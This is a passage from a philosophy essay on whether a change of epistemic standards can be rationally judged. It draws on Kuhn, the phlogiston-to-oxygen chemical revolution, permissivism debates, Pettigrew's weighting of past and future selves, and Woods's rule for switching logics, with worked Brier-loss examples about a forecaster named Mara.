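Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) suggests that this will rarely be enough. Kuhn holds that scientists work within a paradigm, which gives them their theory, methods and standards together. During a revolution the paradigm is itself in dispute, so nobody can use it as neutral ground. Each group "uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence". Kuhn thinks these circular arguments still have value, because they can show an opponent what it would be like to do science in the new way, and that may persuade him. But they can't compel anyone who refuses to enter the circle, because the two sides don't share enough premises and values.

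Kuhn's example of gravity shows how standards can shift. Seventeenth-century scientists had ridiculed the idea that a stone falls because of its nature, and demanded explanations in terms of particles pushing one another. Newton's theory gave no such explanation of gravity, so many people rejected it. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone had accepted that matter simply attracts matter. Einstein later found an explanation of gravity, which made the older demand look reasonable again. Kuhn concludes that dropping the demand neither raised nor lowered the standards of science, and that there is no external standard by which to say it did.

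Kuhn and MacIntyre agree on more than one might expect. For Kuhn, a revolution begins when scientists sense that their paradigm has stopped working in an area it had led them to explore, which is close to what MacIntyre means by failing by one's own standards. Kuhn also rejected the charge of relativism. He thought that most scientists, whatever their paradigm, care most about solving puzzles, and that later theories solve them better, although two people who share this standard may still apply it differently.

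Kuhn and MacIntyre differ over whether the old standards can help in choosing a replacement. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* claims that rejecting one paradigm always means accepting another at the same time, after comparing both with nature and with each other. If that comparison is circular, a scientist can find that her old standards have failed and still have no neutral reason to prefer the new ones. MacIntyre answers that the better rival is the one that can explain why the old standards failed.

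### The chemical revolution

In the 1760s most chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and gave off when they burned. When a metal heated in air turned into a powder, called a calx, they said the metal had lost its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal turned it back into metal, and they said the charcoal had put the phlogiston back. By 1789 Antoine Lavoisier had published a theory that almost reversed this account. A burning substance combines with oxygen from the air, a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away.

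The two parties wanted somewhat different things from a theory. Phlogiston was one of several "principles", substances that were supposed to give their properties to whatever contained them. As Kuhn describes it, chemists expected a theory to explain the qualities of substances, such as why some are acids and others are metals. Phlogiston explained why the metals are so much more alike than their ores, and Lavoisier's reform offered no such explanation. During much of the nineteenth century chemists no longer faulted a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds, but in the twentieth they took up the question again, with great success.

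Lavoisier and his allies wanted to know what each substance was made of, and they used weighing to find out. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang 2010) describes a slow shift from a belief in principles towards a view of matter as made of stable units, which chemists take apart and put together without changing the total weight. The shift began before Lavoisier, who still believed in some principles himself, and continued after chemists had given up parts of his theory.

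Chemists had long known that a metal gets heavier when it turns into a calx, which was awkward for phlogiston theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, show that Georg Stahl, the theory's founder, had several conflicting explanations of the gain in weight. They think that this was not yet crucial, partly because there was no adequate rival. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, Lavoisier avoided an open confrontation over phlogiston for six years, and became more aggressive only after the discovery in 1783 that water is a compound allowed him to complete a reasonably full theory. The history fits Ye's point about the oracle, since known defects did little harm to phlogiston theory until chemists had an alternative.

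Supporters and opponents of the phlogiston theory could both claim the result of an experiment by Joseph Priestley. In 1783 he predicted that a calx would turn back into metal if he heated it in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he believed was phlogiston. He heated lead calx in it with a large burning lens, and saw the calx become metal as the gas disappeared. Lavoisier replied that oxygen from the calx must have combined with the hydrogen to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he could not have noticed any more forming. He repeated it over mercury and found the water. But he kept the phlogiston theory, because Henry Cavendish had by then produced a version of it that also predicted water.

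So far this looks like Kuhn's circle. Richard Kirwan, one of the last prominent defenders of phlogiston, is harder to fit into it.

### Why Kirwan gave up

Kirwan also identified phlogiston with inflammable air. This made his theory easier to test than most, because he could collect inflammable air and experiment on it. In his account, a metal absorbs oxygen from the air when it turns into a calx. The oxygen combines with the phlogiston in the metal to form "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, which stays in the calx and makes it heavier.

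This could be right only if inflammable air and oxygen could form fixed air. Cavendish still believed in phlogiston, but he objected that the fixed air chemists found in such experiments came from impurities. In 1787 Kirwan published his *Essay on Phlogiston*. Madame Lavoisier translated it into French, and Lavoisier and his colleagues added replies. One of them, Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, pointed out that Kirwan had argued only by analogy that metals contain inflammable air, and had not shown it.

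Blumenthal and Ladyman report that in 1791 Kirwan wrote two letters admitting that he had no clear experiment in which inflammable air and oxygen formed fixed air, and so could not show that metals contain inflammable air. He wrote that he was at last laying down his arms and abandoning phlogiston. In a note on a copy of the *Essay*, the University of Illinois gives the same reason and says that the French translation, with its refutations, converted him.

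Kirwan gave up his theory because it required a reaction that he couldn't produce, and he thought a chemist ought to be able to produce it. This reason did not depend on accepting Lavoisier's theory. Cavendish, another phlogiston theorist, had criticised him on similar grounds. The two parties shared enough for Kirwan to see that his theory had failed, even if Kuhn is right that they didn't share enough to settle everything between them.

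Lavoisier's theory also meets MacIntyre's second demand well, at least on this point. It explains why Kirwan failed: hydrogen and oxygen contain no carbon, so they can't make carbon dioxide. It also explains why chemists sometimes found fixed air anyway, because their samples contained some carbon, and why the phlogiston theory had worked as well as it did. Phlogiston chemists were right that burning and the formation of a calx are similar processes, and that something passes between charcoal and a calx, but they had the direction wrong. The phlogiston theory had also explained why metals resemble one another, which Lavoisier's theory couldn't do. His party stopped asking for an explanation of the resemblance instead of accounting for the older theory's success.

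Kirwan's failure did not show that Lavoisier was right. In Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory, inflammable air was water combined with phlogiston, and oxygen was water with its phlogiston removed. This version did not depend on the reaction that had defeated Kirwan. Chang finds it free of contradictions, and thinks it is hard to say which side fitted the evidence better overall. Lavoisier was also wrong that all acids contain oxygen. He expected chemists to extract some from what we call hydrochloric acid, which contains none. He held that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, although gunpowder burns well without any gas around it.

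Blumenthal and Ladyman dispute this view of Cavendish, arguing that phlogiston plays four incompatible roles in his theories. Depending on the reaction, adding phlogiston means removing oxygen and adding water, removing both, removing only oxygen, or removing only water. Their case is the more detailed one, and it relies on consistency, which phlogiston chemists valued too. If they are right, Cavendish's version of the theory also failed by standards that its defenders accepted. Kirwan reported in 1787 that Cavendish had given up phlogiston as well, though Chang counts him among those who never fully took a side.

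Historians still disagree about whether chemists as a whole had good reason to change. Gordin, reviewing Chang's *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), reports that Chang sees no good reasons, intellectual or social, for abandoning phlogiston in favour of Lavoisier's theory. Kusch, in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to prefer Lavoisier. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that it was rational for chemists to eliminate phlogiston but would also have been rational to keep it, because several of them had identified it with hydrogen.

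Chang's strongest evidence is his list of more than 20 people who rejected Lavoisier's system, accepted only parts of it or turned against it later. Their resistance is hard to reconcile with the claim that the evidence compelled everyone. But it doesn't show that Kirwan lacked a good reason to give up phlogiston. He gave it up because his version of the theory had failed in a particular way, and someone who held a different version, or who cared more about explaining the qualities of metals, might not have shared that reason.

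### Standards that explain every failure away

Priestley never gave up phlogiston. In 1796, in *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston*, he addressed the French chemists who had answered Kirwan and invited them to answer him as well. By then his theory had become very hard to test. It relied on two substances that nobody could isolate, phlogiston and a "principle of acidity", and he left open whether they had any weight. He held that exploding inflammable air with oxygen produces an acid. When he found only water, he suggested that the acid had escaped. The two substances could pass through glass in some of his explanations but not in others. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that he could have defended these views indefinitely against almost any experiment. They add that no other leading phlogiston chemist adopted them.

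Explaining failures away can be reasonable once or twice. Priestley's suggestion about the acid might have been true, and Lavoisier also expected better techniques to rescue his theory of acids. Explaining failures away becomes a problem when no result could count against the theory.

The same thing would happen in Mara's test if she had been certain from the start that each event had an independent 10% chance. If eight of the 20 events happened, she would call it bad luck and still give the next event a 10% chance. She would do the same if all 20 happened. She could learn from the record only because she had allowed a 1% chance that her method was wrong.

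Being ready for any result is different from being certain, and it can count against a forecaster. Suppose she says in advance that any number of events from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and eight happen. She gave that result a probability of about 5%, while someone who expected 40% of the events to happen gave it 18%, so the result favours that person's method by almost 4 to 1. But a forecaster who makes no forecast, and finds an explanation afterwards whatever happens, never has a result count against her in this way. For the counter-inductivist, who expects every pattern to break, a run of failures is even a reason for confidence. People who reason in either of these ways will never find that they have failed by their own standards, however badly they do, so any case for changing those standards has to start from outside them.

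## Judging the change by the new standards

Someone deciding whether to change her standards has only her old ones to decide with. The same reasoning supports judging the change by the new ones once she has made it. If Mara asks today whether she was right to start trusting arguments from mechanism, she will use standards that already trust them. She can work out what she would have said a year ago, but she will regard that as the opinion of someone who was ignoring relevant evidence.

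She has to use her new standards, but that doesn't show that the change should ultimately be judged by them. Ye offers an argument that partly supports judging it that way. Ye argues that if a person knows two sets of standards are both rational, the set she holds now has no special authority over the set she would hold later.

### Present and later points of view

The argument is based on the earlier comparison with a woman whose values would change if she had a child. Ye draws on Pettigrew and on the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change what a person values. Ye sets aside another feature of such experiences, which is that nobody knows beforehand what they are like. This feature matters less for Mara, who could have worked out in advance what a person who trusted arguments from mechanism would conclude.

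Ye uses the comparison to answer an objection about plans. Suppose the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that it will rain or that it won't. A man tosses a coin to decide and comes to believe that it will rain. An hour later he remembers the toss and has no new evidence. The toss wasn't evidence about the weather, so it gives him no reason to keep his belief, and he seems free to switch. But he could have foreseen this and, while still believing that it would rain, planned to believe later that it wouldn't. That plan looks irrational for someone who wants true beliefs, because he is planning to believe something he thinks is false. By contrast, a man who likes pizza and steak equally can rationally order pizza today and plan to have steak tomorrow.

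Ye denies that the plan is irrational. Ye doesn't rely on a rule against changing beliefs without new evidence, because it is hard to see why such a rule should bind someone who knows that his earlier belief was arbitrary. The man thinks that keeping his belief in rain is the best way to be right about the weather, but only because he now holds that belief. After the switch he would think the opposite and be just as rational. If a woman's present values needn't always come before the values she would have as a parent, Ye sees no reason why the man's present belief must always come before his later one.

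The obvious objection is that beliefs are judged by whether they are true, and values may not be. Ye replies that although one of the man's two beliefs must be false, he can't tell from this which one it is.

This reply seems right but incomplete, because truth also makes another difference. When a woman becomes a parent, her values change along with her life, and a life that would have disappointed her before may now satisfy her. The change in her values helps to make the choice a good one. The man's change of belief has no effect on the weather, so he lacks the parent's reason for giving the later point of view some weight, even if he also has no reason to favour the present one.

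Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats beliefs and values differently for a related reason. He imagines deciding for a group whose members have different credences. He asks for everyone's credences, treats them as information, and then uses his own. Another member may think hers would have been better, but she can't call the procedure unfair, because everyone forms credences with the same goal of getting at the truth. The others could complain if he used only his own values. Pettigrew concludes that a person whose values change should give some weight to her past and future values, but should decide using her current credences. Ye therefore extends the idea to a case where Pettigrew doesn't apply it.

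### Why Ye accepts an arbitrary choice

Ye concludes that someone who knows that two opposite beliefs are both rational may choose between them arbitrarily. Ye therefore rejects the second step of White's argument, that it is irrational to hold a belief one can choose only arbitrarily. Ye compares choosing a belief to choosing an action: if walking and driving are equally good ways to get home, a person can toss a coin. Ye thinks that a scientist can likewise choose arbitrarily between two theories if one is slightly simpler, the other fits the data slightly better, and it is rational to put either virtue first.

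One might object that flipping a coin is an unreliable way to form beliefs, since it gives the right answer only half the time. Ye replies that rationality can't require reliable methods. If it did, two opposite beliefs on the same evidence could never both be rational, and permissivism would be false even without the objection from arbitrariness.

An opponent could make the weaker demand that the person have no reason to think her method unreliable. Here Ye relies on the point about the oracle, that unreliability counts against a method only if something else is more reliable. Someone who has finished examining her evidence and found that it permits both beliefs can only choose arbitrarily or suspend judgment. If a true belief is worth 1, suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −1, tossing a coin has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so she loses nothing by it.

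The answer depends on those numbers. For the cautious person who counts a false belief as −4, a belief about the coin has an expected value of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so she should suspend judgment. Ye thinks it plausible to weigh truth and error equally, and suggests that people often mind error more for practical reasons. For example, a doctor who is wrong about a tumour's position will operate in the wrong place, while one who suspends judgment will only delay the operation.

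The argument is also harder to make for credences. Ye mostly leaves them aside and assumes that the conclusion carries over. Suppose someone knows that credences of 10% and 40% are both rational on her evidence, and her own credence is 25%. She expects a Brier loss of 0.1875 if she stays there and 0.21 if she moves to either of the others, so she has a reason not to toss the coin. Ye mentions Schoenfield's reply that a person with no opinion may have no precise credence, in which case she has no reason to expect an arbitrary choice to be less accurate than having no opinion. That may be true of someone who has never thought about a question, but Mara already had an answer from her old standards, even if it was a vague one.

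Even if Ye is right about credences too, Mara's new standards don't get much support. The argument applies only when a person knows that both sets of standards are rational, and by her old standards 40% was not a rational credence. The argument clearly needs some condition of this kind. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man who has just taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, knows that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. He shouldn't give that later opinion any authority.

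If Mara's old standards had no authority over her new ones a year ago, her new standards have no authority over her old ones now, so she could go back to 10% tomorrow and be just as rational. On Ye's view, the change would be permissible, but it would be an improvement only by her new standards.

### Giving each point of view a weight

If neither point of view has authority over the other, perhaps each should get some weight. Pettigrew proposes this for values. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She currently cares too much about directing her own work to enjoy being a police officer, but people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

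Suppose, for example, that conservation work is worth 8 to her and would leave her values as they are. Police work is worth 4 by her present values and 9 by the values she would acquire. If her present values get a weight of α and her later ones 1 − α, police work is worth 4α + 9(1 − α). She should join the police only if that is more than 8, which requires α to be less than 0.2.

In general, Pettigrew calculates the value of an act A as

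V(A) = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(A, s),

where P(s) is her current credence that the world is in state s if she does A, Uᵢ(A, s) is how good the outcome is by her values at time i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The idea, as Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for changing selves I*, is that a person facing such a choice should treat herself as a collective of selves who have different values.

Only the values get weights here, and the credences are always the current ones. To apply the method to Mara's change of standards, we have to go beyond Pettigrew and weight her two points of view about accuracy as well. Let w be the weight on her new standards and 1 − w the weight on her old ones. Using the expected Brier losses worked out earlier, where each set favours its own credence by 0.09, the weighted losses are

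- 0.09(1 − w) + 0.33w = 0.09 + 0.24w for a credence of 10%
- 0.18(1 − w) + 0.24w = 0.18 + 0.06w for a credence of 40%.

The loss for 40% is lower only when w, the weight given to the new standards, is more than 1/2. With logarithmic loss, it is lower whenever w is more than about 0.42.

| Weight on the new standards | Brier loss at 10% | Brier loss at 40% | Logarithmic loss at 10% | Logarithmic loss at 40% |
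|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.490 | 0.582 |
| 45% | 0.198 | 0.207 | 0.622 | 0.606 |
| 75% | 0.270 | 0.225 | 0.819 | 0.643 |

At a weight of 45%, the change is a mistake according to Brier loss and an improvement according to logarithmic loss.

We have no basis in Mara's case for choosing which weight to use. She held her old standards for most of her adult life, but she may hold the new ones for the rest of it. Weighting each set by the probability that it is the better guide to the truth would be more relevant. But she would need some standards to estimate that probability, and if she used either set, the other would get very little weight. Choosing a measure is no easier. Logarithmic loss makes more sense for someone who faces many very cheap and very expensive precautions, but which precautions are available has no bearing on whether she was right to trust arguments from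 mechanism.

Weighting also tends to favour a credence that neither set of standards recommends, because the weighted Brier loss is lowest at the weighted average of the two credences. With equal weights, that average is 25%, so Mara should have stopped halfway. She should have moved to 40% only if her old standards got no weight.

### Any change that takes hold approves of itself

The main objection to judging by the new standards is that any change will look like an improvement by those standards, whatever caused it. Suppose a drug had altered Mara's standards so that the same evidence took her to 90%. She should then expect, by her new standards, a Brier loss of 0.09 from 90% and 0.73 from 10%. If we judged each change by the standards it produced, the drug would seem to have improved her expected accuracy by 0.64, about seven times the 0.09 improvement from her year of reading.

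Under Brier loss, the apparent improvement is always the square of the distance between the two credences, so the verdict becomes more favourable the further a person has moved. Weighting the two sets of standards doesn't correct this. By her old standards, the drug would have raised her expected loss by the same 0.64, so the weighted verdict favours the drug whenever the new standards get more than half the weight. The same is true of any change of credence, whatever its size or cause.

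People who design public policy have a similar problem. A nudge steers people towards one option without forbidding the others, and one test of whether it is legitimate is whether the people it affects judge it to be. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry about this test. Sometimes a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, and they then approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

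Someone whose values change may not approve afterwards of the choice that changed them. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and her book will fall short of them, so she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had. Because Cheragh can regret her choice, we would learn something if she didn't regret it. We learn nothing from Mara's approval of her new credence, because she could not have regretted it while holding the standards that support it. MacIntyre would also expect the new standards to explain why the old ones failed, but that test applies only where the old ones did fail.

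But Mara can approve of her new credence and still have doubts about how she came by it. If she found out that someone had drugged her, she would probably be worried, even though 90% still seemed right. This suggests that we could keep judging by the new standards, as long as we limit what may cause a change.

### Can limits on the cause help?

Schoenfield discusses two cases, DRUG and ZAPPER, in which the cause of a belief seems to count against it. In DRUG, a student works through a logic problem and reaches an answer. He then learns that his teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put a drug in his coffee that makes people get nearly all such problems wrong. In ZAPPER, a woman has evidence that proves either a claim or its opposite, and she concludes that the claim is true. She then learns that a scientist tossed a coin to decide which conclusion would seem to her to have a good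 argument. Both should become less confident in their conclusions.

The student can't reply that his answer is correct and that he therefore wasn't drugged, because he would be relying on the reasoning that is in doubt. He has to set that reasoning aside and ask how likely he was to get the problem right, perhaps by imagining that he had known about the coin beforehand. If he gets 95% of such problems right when sober and 5% when drugged, he had a 50% chance.

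Schoenfield offers two principles that could explain why he should be less confident:

- **Rational Independence:** he should lose confidence if, leaving his reasoning aside, there was a significant chance that the belief he reached would be irrational.
- **Truth Independence:** he should lose confidence if, leaving his reasoning aside, there was a significant chance that the belief he reached would be false.

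DRUG and ZAPPER don't help us choose between Rational Independence and Truth Independence, because the people in those cases were at risk of being both irrational and wrong. A religious upbringing is different, if we assume that the evidence about God permits more than one rational belief. A child whose community teaches her rational standards will end up with a rational belief, but the community would have taught her the same belief whether or not it was true. She can therefore keep it under Rational Independence but not under Truth Independence.

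Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence because it would require people to give up too many beliefs. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, with nobody to influence him, and comes to believe in God after considering all the arguments. He knows that the same evidence would also permit atheism. If he sets his reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting the rational belief he reached to be the true one. Truth Independence would therefore require him to give it up, although nothing was wrong with what caused it. Nobody could then keep a belief in a case she knew to be permissive, which a permissivist can't accept.

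If only Rational Independence is left, it puts a weak limit on causes. Suppose a drug is certain to give Mara some rational set of standards, chosen at random. By her old standards she shouldn't take it, but if she has already taken it, Schoenfield would tell her not to worry. Ekaterina Vavova, whom Schoenfield names as an opponent, holds that learning of such a cause should always lower a person's confidence. Rational Independence is hard to apply even to ordinary drugs, because Mara would have to know whether her new standards might be irrational, and her old and new standards may disagree about that.

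If we try to limit the causes directly, no simple list seems to work. We shouldn't exclude all drugs, since a medicine that relieves depression may also stop someone from expecting the worst. Nor should we exclude chance. As Schoenfield points out, someone who ends up at a restaurant by chance needn't doubt what she then believes about it. Similarly, it wouldn't matter if Mara had started reading about AI only because somebody had left a book on a train.

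The problem in ZAPPER is that the argument would have seemed good to the woman even if it had been bad. Mara can ask whether the same is true of her year of reading. Suppose that people who study a field as she did come to trust its arguments from mechanism 60% of the time if such arguments have done well there, and 20% of the time if they have done badly. Then she was three times as likely to come to trust them if they do well in her field as if they do badly. But if a drug convinces 95% of people whether the arguments in their field have done well or badly, they learn nothing about the arguments from being convinced by it.

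This is a better limit, and it excludes the drug and probably most cults. But it relies on evidence about where such arguments have worked well. Mara can accept that evidence before and after her change, because her old standards were based on track records and her new ones still include them. A cult member may not accept it. If his new standards treat his conversion as a sign that the leader is right, he will approve of the conversion's cause as well as its result. Anyone who says he is wrong is no longer judging by his new standards alone.

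### Changes that happen slowly

Many people change their standards gradually, not in the single step we have assumed so far. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who gradually acquire values on purpose, such as a student who takes a class in classical music because she hopes to learn to appreciate it. She already sees something in the music but knows that she doesn't yet see it well, and her partial appreciation gives her a reason to continue. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. They explain how the student can move towards new values that her old ones don't support, without simply leaping to them.

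Mara's year may have been like this. Halfway through, she might have given arguments from mechanism a little weight while thinking she was still a poor judge of them. We can calculate how this affects the conflict between her standards.

Suppose she goes from 10% to 40% on the same evidence in n equal steps, and her standards change a little each time to match her new credence. Each step is 0.3/n, so just before taking it she expects it to add (0.3/n)² = 0.09/n² to her Brier loss. These additions total 0.09/n, which is 0.03 for three steps of 10 percentage points and 0.003 for 30 steps of one point. But moving to 40% adds 0.09 to her expected loss by her original standards, however many steps she takes.

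The totals differ because Mara judges each step by the standards she holds when she considers it. With three steps, someone who stayed at 10% would expect to lose 0.01 on the first, a further 0.03 on the second and a further 0.05 on the third. Mara expects to lose 0.01 on each, because she is already at 30% when she considers moving to 40%.

This may help explain why people find slow changes easy to accept. At every stage Mara has only a tiny reason to stop, which she could easily overlook. But it gives us no reason to think slow changes are more rational, because the arithmetic is the same whatever she ends up believing. She could go from 10% to complete certainty in steps of one percentage point, and the losses she expected along the way would add up to only 0.009. If small steps were enough to justify a change, a cult could justify converting someone to any belief by doing it gradually.

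Pettigrew gives an example of a slow change that does seem harmless. Someone's evidence permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47 that the stock market will crash. He starts at 0.45 and drifts up to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. Pettigrew thinks we would call him rational, although we might worry if he kept moving back and forth. The drift is acceptable because every credence he passes through is rational, not because he moves slowly. If Mara's old standards were vague enough to allow anything up to 20%, she could have drifted that far without violating them, but not to 40%.

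Callard's student differs from someone who merely drifts, because she is trying to learn. She can know where she is going, since she can aim to love classical music before she does. Beliefs are more complicated. If Mara's credence was 10%, and she trusted her later judgment more than her present one and knew that it would put her at 40%, she should have moved to 40% at once. If she was still finding out how good the arguments were, she can't have known where she would end up. If she gave herself a 20% chance of ending at 40%, her other possible credences should have averaged 2.5%, to keep the overall average at 10%.

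We can therefore ask whether a slow change could have gone the other way. If Mara would have dropped to 2% or 3% had the arguments turned out to be poor, her reading was at least an attempt to learn. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he has only begun to understand, but his teachers have decided in advance what he will come to believe. A slow change also leaves time for tests. Mara could have paused at 20%, used arguments from mechanism to forecast a few developments in AI, and waited to see how accurate the forecasts were before giving such arguments more weight.

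## Asking both sets to agree, or judging from outside both

If we can't rely on either set of standards alone, we could require a change to be acceptable under both. *Logical Partisanhood* (Woods 2018) proposes such a rule for changes of logic. A person's logic, her rules about what follows from what, is part of her epistemic standards.

### Two logics that recommend each other

Some philosophers think people should choose a logic as scientists choose a theory, by comparing the virtues of the candidates. Woods concentrates on two virtues, strength and informativeness. One logic is stronger than another if it can prove more of ordinary mathematics, and more informative if we learn more from its proofs about why the conclusion follows. But anyone comparing two logics has to reason with the logic she already has. If the comparison persuades her to switch, she may get a different result when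 she repeats it with her new logic.

Woods's main example is a dispute between John Burgess and Neil Tennant about a logic that Tennant devised. In ordinary mathematics, someone who has proved a lemma can use it to prove a theorem, and the theorem then follows from the premises used to prove the lemma. Tennant's logic doesn't always allow this, which looks disastrous for mathematics. But Tennant has a result that seems to solve the problem. Whenever a conclusion follows by ordinary logic from some premises, someone using his logic can either derive it from some of those premises or show that the premises contradict one another.

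A mathematician who uses ordinary logic should therefore think that Tennant's is about as strong as her own. She should also find it more informative, because its proofs use only the premises they need. So she should switch. But then she may rely only on proofs that are valid in Tennant's logic. Woods doubts that anyone has given such a proof of Tennant's result, and suspects that a fully explicit one would be too long to write out. Without the result, she has no reason to think that her new logic is strong enough for mathematics. So she should switch back, which gives her the same reason as before to adopt Tennant's logic.

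Woods admits that Tennant may have an acceptable proof. If so, the example describes only the years before Tennant found it. But Woods thinks several other unorthodox logics have the same problem, because their defenders also use ordinary logic to show that little is lost by giving it up.

To prevent such cycles, Woods proposes that a person keep her present logic unless switching to the other is no worse than staying by the standards of both logics. He also favours a stricter version, which requires switching to be better by both standards. He rejects the suggestion that she break the cycle by choosing arbitrarily. That might be reasonable if the two logics seemed equally good, but here she has a clear reason to leave whichever one she is using.

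Neither logic passes Lewis's test for immodesty, because by each logic's standards the other is better. Lewis thought that someone who trusts a method that fails the test should switch to the rival that is better by that method's standards. With only these two logics to choose from, she would switch back and forth forever. Woods's rule allows her to keep the logic she has.

### What joint approval means for Mara

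Mara's old and new standards are both immodest, so by the old ones she should expect any other credence to be less accurate than her current one. When both sets of standards are immodest, Woods's rule therefore always favours keeping the old ones, and requiring both sets to approve a change amounts to giving the old standards a veto.

Once the change is complete, the new standards can rule out a change back. If Mara, now at 40%, considers going back to 10%, the move fails by her present standards, so under the rule she should stay at 40%. Woods accepts a similar result for logic, that someone who starts with Tennant's logic should keep it. He thinks epistemology is more about avoiding bad positions than escaping them, and that most people fortunately start with a stronger logic. This is less reassuring about epistemic standards in general, because some people do start with bad ones. Under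 the rule, the man who grew up trusting an oracle would have to keep trusting it.

The rule would forbid Mara's change, but Woods's reason for the rule also doesn't apply to her. The rule is supposed to prevent cycling between sets of standards, and she is in no danger of that because neither of her sets recommends leaving it.

Joint approval is more useful when the two sides share some ground. Woods compares ordinary logic with intuitionistic logic, in which proving that something exists generally requires showing how to find an example. The two overlap enough for both sides to agree on how well each logic does. Mara could find similar ground by testing herself on 40 arguments about settled questions, as described earlier. If she did well, she might be able to justify the change by both sets of standards, by the old ones because of her record and by the new ones partly because of the arguments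 themselves. Woods allows the two sides to have different reasons. He thinks it would be too strict to count only reasons available in the weaker logic, because a person who starts with the stronger one would have to ignore evidence she has.

The two sets also agree about credences that neither recommends. Suppose Mara's adviser doesn't know which set to trust, and a third person suggests 90%. By the old standards, a credence of 90% adds 0.64 to the expected Brier loss, and 40% adds 0.09. By the new ones, 90% adds 0.25 and 40% adds nothing. Both sets therefore favour 40% over 90%. They also favour 10% over 5%, and in general the nearer end of the range from 10% to 40% over any credence outside it. Within the range, any change that improves a credence by one set worsens it by the other, so the adviser can't use agreement to choose between 10%, 25% and 40%.

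### One correct set

A defender of uniqueness can deny that the verdict has to come from the old standards or the new ones. If each body of evidence permits only one rational credence, we can judge Mara's change by how close it brought her to that credence.

Suppose the correct standards give a credence of r on her evidence. By those standards, moving from 10% to 40% changes her expected Brier loss by

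(r − 0.4)² − (r − 0.1)² = 0.15 − 0.6r.

The move is an improvement if r is more than 25%. If r is 20%, the move adds 0.03 to her expected loss, and if r is 60%, it removes 0.21. Whether it is an improvement doesn't depend on either of her sets of standards being correct.

This verdict doesn't depend on what Mara or anyone else believes, so it won't change when she changes her mind, and a man who joins a cult can't make his conversion rational by approving of it. Uniqueness also explains how someone could rationally leave the oracle. If the correct standards give the oracle no authority, he shouldn't believe what it tells him, even if his own standards require him to.

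An improvement of this kind needn't come from good reasoning. A blow to the head might move someone from the wrong credence to the right one. A defender of uniqueness can say that the person's new credence fits her evidence but that she deserves no credit for it, which seems right.

The difficulty is finding out what r is. By Mara's old standards it is 10% and by her new ones 40%, so she gets the same two opposite verdicts as before. Knowing that there is one correct time doesn't tell two people whose watches disagree which watch is right. They can check a third clock, but Mara has only her own standards for deciding which credence is correct.

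Podgorski's *Dynamic Permissivism* describes a picture that makes uniqueness attractive. We think of evidence as weights on a pair of scales, with evidence for a claim on one side and evidence against it on the other. However the weights are placed, they can't lift both sides at once, so it seems the same evidence can't support both a claim and its denial. Mara and her former self can both accept this picture. They disagree about whether arguments from mechanism count as evidence at all.

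Uniqueness does affect how Mara should regard people who disagree with her. Suppose several colleagues have read everything she has and are still at 10%. If she is a permissivist, she can think that everyone, including her, is reasoning well. If she accepts uniqueness, she has to think that somebody has made a mistake, and she needs a reason to believe it wasn't her. She might check how often she and her colleagues have been right about similar questions. Their records could move her towards 10%, but she would again be relying on standards they all share, and she could have checked the records without accepting uniqueness.

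### Commitments that nothing justifies in advance

We could instead stop requiring that some set of standards justify every change. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes this approach to scientific revolutions in *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Empirical Stance* (2002). He accepts Kuhn's view that such revolutions are radical. On his account, people who have gone through a revolution can make sense of the old view and approve of the change, but people who still held the old view found the new one absurd. They could adopt it without being able to justify doing so.

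We admire these revolutions, so van Fraassen thinks it would be paradoxical to call the scientists who took part irrational. Ordinary decision theory doesn't help, because it judges a decision by the probabilities and values a person has beforehand, and in a revolution those are in dispute. He concludes that forming opinions always involves some choice, and that rationality only limits what people may choose. On this view, called voluntarism, people don't have to show that reason requires a change before they make it.

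Van Fraassen uses the word "stance" for an attitude that a person commits herself to. A stance may include beliefs, but it also includes values, intentions and commitments. He thinks empiricism is a stance rather than a factual claim. Mara's old rule that only track records count could be a stance too. It would then be partly a decision about how to conduct her inquiries, and we could ask whether she may revise it without first proving it wrong.

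Van Fraassen points out that if a person is committed to a policy for forming opinions, changing the policy seems to break the commitment. But if she could never change it, she could never admit that she might be wrong. He suggests that something like emotion, in a very general sense taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, moves people from the old policy to the new one. Emotion can change what seems possible to a person and what seems worth doing, even when no new evidence compels the change.

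In *Being moved by a way the world is not*, Jones (2009) objects that this doesn't tell people who still hold the old view why they should trust what they feel. He tries to answer this with the example of a William Everson poem that describes waterbirds as praising God. Jones doesn't believe in God, but the poem moves him deeply. He thinks his response shows that he sees some merit in the poem as a description of the world, and so sees himself as having a reason to take its view seriously. He expects such feelings to matter more in the early stages of a change, when people begin to consider and explore a view, than in the later stages, when they come to believe it.

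This seems a sensible limit. If an argument from mechanism gripped Mara while she was still at 10%, she had a reason to read further and find out whether such arguments are any good. But she can feel that an idea is worth exploring and still think it's probably false, so the feeling isn't enough to move her from 10% to 40%.

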